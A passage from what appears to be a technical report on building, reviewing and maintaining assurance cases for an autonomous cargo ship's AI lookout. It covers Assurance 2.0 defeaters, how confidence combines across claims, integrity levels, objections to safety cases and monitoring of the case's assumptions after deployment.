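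The logs should help the author repair the pattern. Suppose both teams stopped at the blank for a measurable limit, because the safe distance from one vessel depended on where the others were, and both added a claim about what the boat does when its duties conflict. The teams had no contact, so the author has good reason to adopt that change. The revised pattern then needs a new use case and, ideally, new teams, because the original teams know the harbour file and may remember its flaws.

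Some results should count as a failure of the pattern, whatever its scores. The worst is a planted flaw that both teams and both reviewers miss. If they all accepted the contract with no limit on the age of position data, the pattern would have helped to produce a convincing safety argument for a ship that turns too late. The pattern should also fail if the two teams reach opposite conclusions about the top claim from the same file, because an Administration's decision to approve a ship would then depend on who wrote the safety case.

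Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. A team that finds all five planted flaws could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. The organiser also chose the flaws, so they are ones somebody already knew to look for. With only two teams, a difference between them may come from their experience rather than the pattern. To show that the pattern is better than ordinary practice, the organiser would need more teams to write arguments from the same files without it.

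AI models could make the test cheaper. A builder could have a current model fill in the pattern 20 times from the same file, then fix any blanks it interprets inconsistently before paying for human teams. Agreement between the runs would prove little, since one model is likely to repeat its own mistakes. The Elephant-Goldfish paper similarly warns that agreement among its AI judges does not establish that they judged the reviewers' findings correctly.

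Three use cases of this size would also miss problems that appear only when an assurance case gets large. A trial on one encounter would not have revealed the tangled structure that led McGeorge and Glomsrud to abandon a single argument for their ferry. At least one use case should therefore cover a whole voyage, with the suppliers' modules written separately, even if the teams need months to finish it.

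## Reviewing the case and keeping it valid

A surveyor at the Administration, or at the classification society acting for it, judges the cargo ship's finished case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that assessors review the developers' case rather than rebuild it, although they may commission their own analyses. A surveyor may have a few weeks to examine several years of work, so the checks should be ordered to expose fatal problems early.

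### Reading the case

Software can do most of the completeness check, because it concerns only the argument's structure. The argument should have one top claim, everything should connect to that claim, and every branch should end in evidence, a declared assumption or a separate module. In the cargo ship's safety case, this check finds the undeveloped goal G9.1, detection by night. The surveyor can send the case back without opening a trial report, unless the owner limits the operating envelope to daylight.

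A person needs to check that the case is readable, since cases often run to several hundred pages. A practical test is to pick one hazard, such as the missing boat, and follow it from the top claim down to the raw trial data. If the surveyor gets lost, the case has a real fault, because the ship's operators will get lost too. *LLMs as Judges* turns review criteria into logical rules and uses them to prompt a language model, but still keeps a person in the loop. A model's list of queries would be a good starting point for the surveyor.

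Reviewers next check whether each step of the argument follows. Bloomfield and Rushby want the lower claims, if true, to guarantee the upper one. If they only make it likely, a claim is missing. For example, the contracts of the lookout, the planner and motion control do not guarantee a 500-metre gap unless the refinements between them and the assumptions about the boat also hold. An argument over a list of hazards also has to cover combinations of them, such as heavy rain on a night when a steering pump has failed.

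Next, the surveyor can check that the evidence is genuine by choosing a few reports at random, asking for the original recordings, and comparing dates, sunset times and software versions. Checking that it is relevant takes more thought. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Here, the measured claim is that the network found the boat on all 299 approaches, and the useful claim is that the lookout finds small boats at night. Someone has to justify inferring the second from the first.

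Their example of a bad step is concluding that American bombers in the Second World War needed armour on the fuselage because the planes that returned had more bullet holes per square foot there than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, because the planes hit there had not come back. An encounter log taken from the cargo ship's own world model has the same flaw, since it leaves out every boat the lookout missed.

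The surveyor can also ask how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the lookout detects the boat on all 20 night approaches. The chance of this is 82% if the true detection rate is 99% and 12% if it is 90%, so the result is about seven times as likely at the higher rate. A perfect score in daylight is about equally likely whether or not the lookout works at night, so it provides no evidence about night detection, however many daylight approaches the builder adds.

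### Three defeaters for the crossing

After testing the reasons to believe the case, the surveyor can use Assurance 2.0 to search systematically for reasons to doubt it. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 from the Claims, Arguments, Evidence approach. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) combines the search for doubts with a small set of standard reasoning steps. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that reviewers have looked for doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

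Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, and the claim it affects then counts as unsupported until someone investigates. The investigator turns the doubt into a specific defeater with its own argument and evidence. A defeater that holds up removes the support for the claim but does not prove the claim false. The builder then has to change the argument or the ship, or show that the flaw is too small to matter and accept it as a residual doubt. A defeater that turns out to be wrong stays on file for later reviewers who may have the same worry.

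Three defeaters against the night crossing might look like this, with illustrative findings:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat's skipper may slow down on seeing the ship turn | The assumption that the boat keeps its course and speed | The ship could pass about 220 m away | Sustained: the builder changes the manoeuvre |
| The ship's computer may be slower than the one in the detection trials | The night trial report | No image waits more than 2 seconds, even near a bright harbour | Refuted |
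| The 299 night approaches used only ten boats | The claim that the lookout detects small boats 99% of the time | It could miss up to 26% of boats | Sustained: the builder asks to accept it as a residual doubt |

Rule 17 requires the skipper of a small boat to hold speed, but a nervous skipper may slow down. The ship passes behind the boat, so slowing down leaves the boat closer to the ship's new track. A 30-degree turn begun at 1.41 nautical miles normally leaves about 620 metres between them. If the boat drops to 5 knots as the ship completes the turn, and the ship does nothing more, the distance shrinks to about 220 metres. A 45-degree turn at the same rate would leave about 600 metres in the same situation. The builder should therefore raise the minimum turn in the requirements and the monitor's rules, and simulate boats that slow down.

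The surveyor should reject the builder's request about the ten boats. If whether the lookout sees a boat depends mostly on its hull and light, 30 approaches by one boat provide little more evidence than a single approach. A lookout that detects ten different boats without a miss could still, at 95% confidence, fail on a quarter of all boats. Bloomfield and Rushby let an author keep a doubt only if its risk, both alone and combined with that of similar doubts, is below a threshold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds the corollary that a case has failed if a significant doubt remains and nobody can mitigate it. It also notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves thresholds to practitioners, so the owner and the Administration should set them along with the evaluation criteria.

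Counting defeaters is a poor substitute for such a threshold. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score based on the share of raised defeaters that have been resolved, here two out of three. The builder could raise it to 22 out of 23 by adding 20 trivial defeaters and refuting them. A consistent record of each defeater would help reviewers more, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes one. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) also covers a method that argues entirely by refuting every reason the top claim could be false. This method suits a narrow claim, such as the turn time, better than a claim about a whole voyage, where nobody can list every reason.

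### How doubt adds up

Suppose the ship keeps clear of the boat only if five claims are all true. The lookout, the planner and motion control meet their contracts, the simulator is accurate enough, and the ship notices when it leaves its envelope. If the surveyor's doubts about the five are independent, the confidence in all of them together is the product:

```
95% confidence in each:   0.95^5 ≈ 0.77
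99% confidence in each:   0.99^5 ≈ 0.95
```

A case can therefore look solid at every point and still leave nearly a one-in-four chance that something in it is wrong. These figures describe the surveyor's confidence, not the ship's performance. For example, a surveyor might be 95% confident that the lookout detects 99% of boats. McGeorge and Glomsrud keep performance rates such as the 99% out of the confidence calculation.

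The claims are rarely independent, because several of them rest on the same support. The evidence for the planner and for the safe passing distance may come from one simulator, one test team and one set of assumptions about boats. This matters less than it seems when five claims must all be true and each is held with 95% confidence. Confidence that all five are true ranges from 75%, if the doubts never overlap, to 95%, if they overlap completely. Multiplying the five figures as if the claims were independent gives 77%, which is close to the cautious end of that range.

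Assuming independence is much more dangerous where one piece of evidence backs up another. Suppose sea trials and simulations each give the surveyor 90% confidence that the lookout works. If their flaws are unrelated, the remaining doubt is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they share a flaw, such as including only steel-hulled boats, the doubt stays at 10%.

Many reviewers distrust such numbers altogether. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies different formulas to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. The results range from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the claims relate to one another, which is itself a matter of judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplication for general use. Multiplying the confidences of four claims at 95% gives 81%, and, oddly, deleting one of the claims raises the total. Graydon and Holloway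 examined 12 published methods and got implausible results from all of them by altering the inventors' own examples.

Numerical risk estimates can also lead people to discount a warning. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, engineers worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that understated the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby favour using numbers and cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. McGeorge and Glomsrud reject subjective probabilities because there is no objective way to assign them.

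The figures for individual claims are more useful than the total. Five claims at 95% multiply to about 77%, and so do four at 99% and one at 80%. The second case has one weak claim to repair, while the first needs work on all five. The surveyor can use the individual figures to decide where to look next, but should not treat any total as a pass mark.

### How much rigour is enough

Thorough evidence is expensive, so most safety standards require less of it where less is at stake. Rushby (2017) notes that DO-178C, the airliner software guideline, has 71 objectives at its most critical level and 69, 62 and 26 at the less critical ones, while the number that need an independent check falls from 33 to 5. Rushby asks what is lost at the lower levels, and how much.

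Barker and colleagues want to scale the evidence for autonomous ships in a similar way. The required rigour rises with the safety integrity level assigned by the hazard analysis and with the AI's role and class under ISO/IEC TR 5469. They also recommend a "crawl, walk, run" approach, in which a ship starts with a narrow operating envelope and close human control and gains more freedom as evidence builds up.

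McGeorge and Glomsrud reject integrity levels because technology changes too fast. They propose that reviewers instead judge the argument's strength and objectivity. An argument is strong if it rests on enough relevant knowledge. It is objective if the developers have guarded against bias, conflicts of interest and obsolete habits.

The cargo ship's lookout is a useful test of both positions. Under IEC 61508, the lowest integrity level for a safety function that acts on demand allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. A lookout that misses 1% of boats is on the border between the lowest level and the next. If the hazard analysis called for one miss in 1,000, the builder would need 2,995 independent night approaches without a miss, not 299. Setting a level therefore requires deciding whether 99% is good enough. A reviewer who looked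 only at the argument might accept a very strong case for a target that is too weak.

Levels are less useful as a guide to method. A supplier could meet all of Barker and colleagues' criteria for training data with a list of object classes that leaves out kayaks. A reviewer who assesses the argument directly would check whether the data match the craft on the route and find that kayaks are missing.

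Direct assessment also has a weakness: McGeorge and Glomsrud don't say how strong an argument must be. Two surveyors may therefore disagree, and a supplier can't tell in advance how much testing to pay for. The sensible combination is to take the failure target and the degree of independent checking from an integrity level, treat prescribed methods as a minimum, and judge the case on the strength of its argument. This is compatible with the method of Barker and colleagues, which they offer as evidence within a safety case and not as a replacement for one.

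### Objections to assurance cases

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that asking people to show a system is safe invites confirmation bias, and that engineers should instead try to show it is unsafe. Assurance 2.0 adopts much of this advice, but builders who list their own defeaters will tend to choose ones they can refute. The surveyor should therefore write some defeaters before reading the builder's, or ask a rival supplier to.

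A second complaint is that the document replaces the safety work. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing about general-purpose AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite two names for this problem, "paper safety" and "shelf-ware". They reply that a proper safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, and that a case written only to justify deployment misuses the method.

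Practice often falls short of this. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that engineers sometimes draw GSN diagrams to document decisions they have already made. A surveyor can test for this by asking the builder to name a design decision that the case changed. For the cargo ship, the change from a 30-degree to a 45-degree turn would be a good answer.

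Leveson also objected that there was little evidence that safety cases work. The best reply is that some reasoned argument about the design is unavoidable, because testing alone is not enough. Airliner software must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. But this doesn't show that a written assurance case works better than a good standard, and airliners achieved their safety record largely under standards. Leveson's objection still stands, so a surveyor has reason to treat a well-made case as a means of finding problems and give no credit for its format.

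### Which changes reopen which claims

Approval applies to the ship as it was on the day. A case divided by contracts limits how much a change reopens, provided someone works out which contracts it affects:

| Change | Claims to reopen | Evidence to repeat | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained detection network | The network's data, training and verification; the lookout's guarantee; the simulated lookout errors | Tests on unseen images; old recordings run through the new network; timing on the ship's computer | Turning trials; planner tests, if the errors are no worse |
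| New camera | The lookout's guarantee, including the age of positions; the relevance of the training data | Detection trials and timing tests with the new camera | Motion control; planner tests, if the errors are no worse |
| New route | The envelope, hazard list and fallbacks; the relevance of the training data | Small-boat and depth surveys; night trials where craft or shore lights differ | Motion control; planner tests for encounters already covered |
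| More ships per operator | The operator's response times | Trials with the new workload | Lookout, planner and motion control |

After retraining, the builder should compare the old and new networks on each type of craft. If developers keep choosing the version that scores best on the verification images, they are in effect training on those images, and the independent team has to collect new ones.

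A new route is easy to overlook because no component changes. If the owner reviews the case only when the software version changes, the ship could start sailing past a kayak club while its case still relies on evidence from a coast without one. Ten updates that each seemed too minor to reopen a claim may together make the ship substantially different from the one assessed, so the Administration should also require a full review at fixed intervals.

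### Testing the assumptions at sea

Some changes happen without the owner doing anything, such as a new marina opening beside the route. Barker and colleagues recommend monitoring after deployment, incident reports and feedback from those affected, so that experience tests the safety case's assumptions. For the cargo ship, each important assumption needs a measurement and a limit that the owner sets in advance:

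| Assumption | Measurement | Reopen the claim when |
|---|---|---|
| The ship turns at least 30° in a minute | Time and angle of every turn | Any turn is slower with both pumps working |
| The boat's position is at most 5 seconds old | Time stamp on each camera image | Any position used in an avoiding turn is older |
| The lookout detects 99% of boats by 1.5 nautical miles | Range at which each boat first appears | Six late detections in 200 approaches |
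| Small boats are as rare as the survey found | Shore radar and sample recordings | Traffic exceeds the survey's upper estimate |

The limit of six allows for chance. A lookout that meets its guarantee will average two late detections in 200 approaches, and has less than a 2% chance of six or more. But the ship can record only the boats it eventually saw, which is Wald's problem again. Someone has to compare the ship's log with an independent source, such as a shore radar or a person watching randomly chosen hours of video.

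Trouble-free service can also strengthen the case. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with no other information, a system that has completed a period without failures has about an even chance of completing another of the same length. If reviewers were already 95% confident that the system had no critical faults, they can expect it to run without failures for about ten times the period already completed. Approval can therefore grow in steps, from a few months on one ship to longer periods and more ships. The MASS Code's provisional certificate would suit the first step. The calculation starts again if the software or the route changes significantly.

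Tracing the effects of changes by hand is slow. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, cite a 2015 study which found that practitioners mostly worked this way, sometimes with no record of which evidence supported which claim. Wei and colleagues instead store the assurance case as a model that software can read, and link its claims to the requirements, hazard analyses and design models they depend on. When an engineer changes one of these, the software identifies the affected claims and reruns the checks.

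The study tried this method on an autonomous underwater vehicle. Part of the evidence is a mathematical model of the vehicle's safety controller, and a theorem prover checks the model's properties from within the assurance case. The method's developers also built a prototype that re-evaluates the case after launch using data from the running system. Because they ran the trial themselves on a single vehicle, it does not show how well the method would work for a ship with many suppliers and hundreds of pages of argument.

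For the cargo ship, such a system could re-evaluate the turning claim after every voyage. It would help much less with the lookout claim. If the network stopped detecting kayaks, no measurement on board would change, and the software would keep marking the claim as supported. A surveyor should therefore ask which claims the live data cannot test and how often a person will check them.

The owner and the Administration must also agree on what the ship may do when a claim fails at sea. The ship can safely narrow its own operating envelope, for example by ending night sailing after six late detections. A person should have to approve widening it again, because the ship might otherwise widen it for winter based on good data from calm months.
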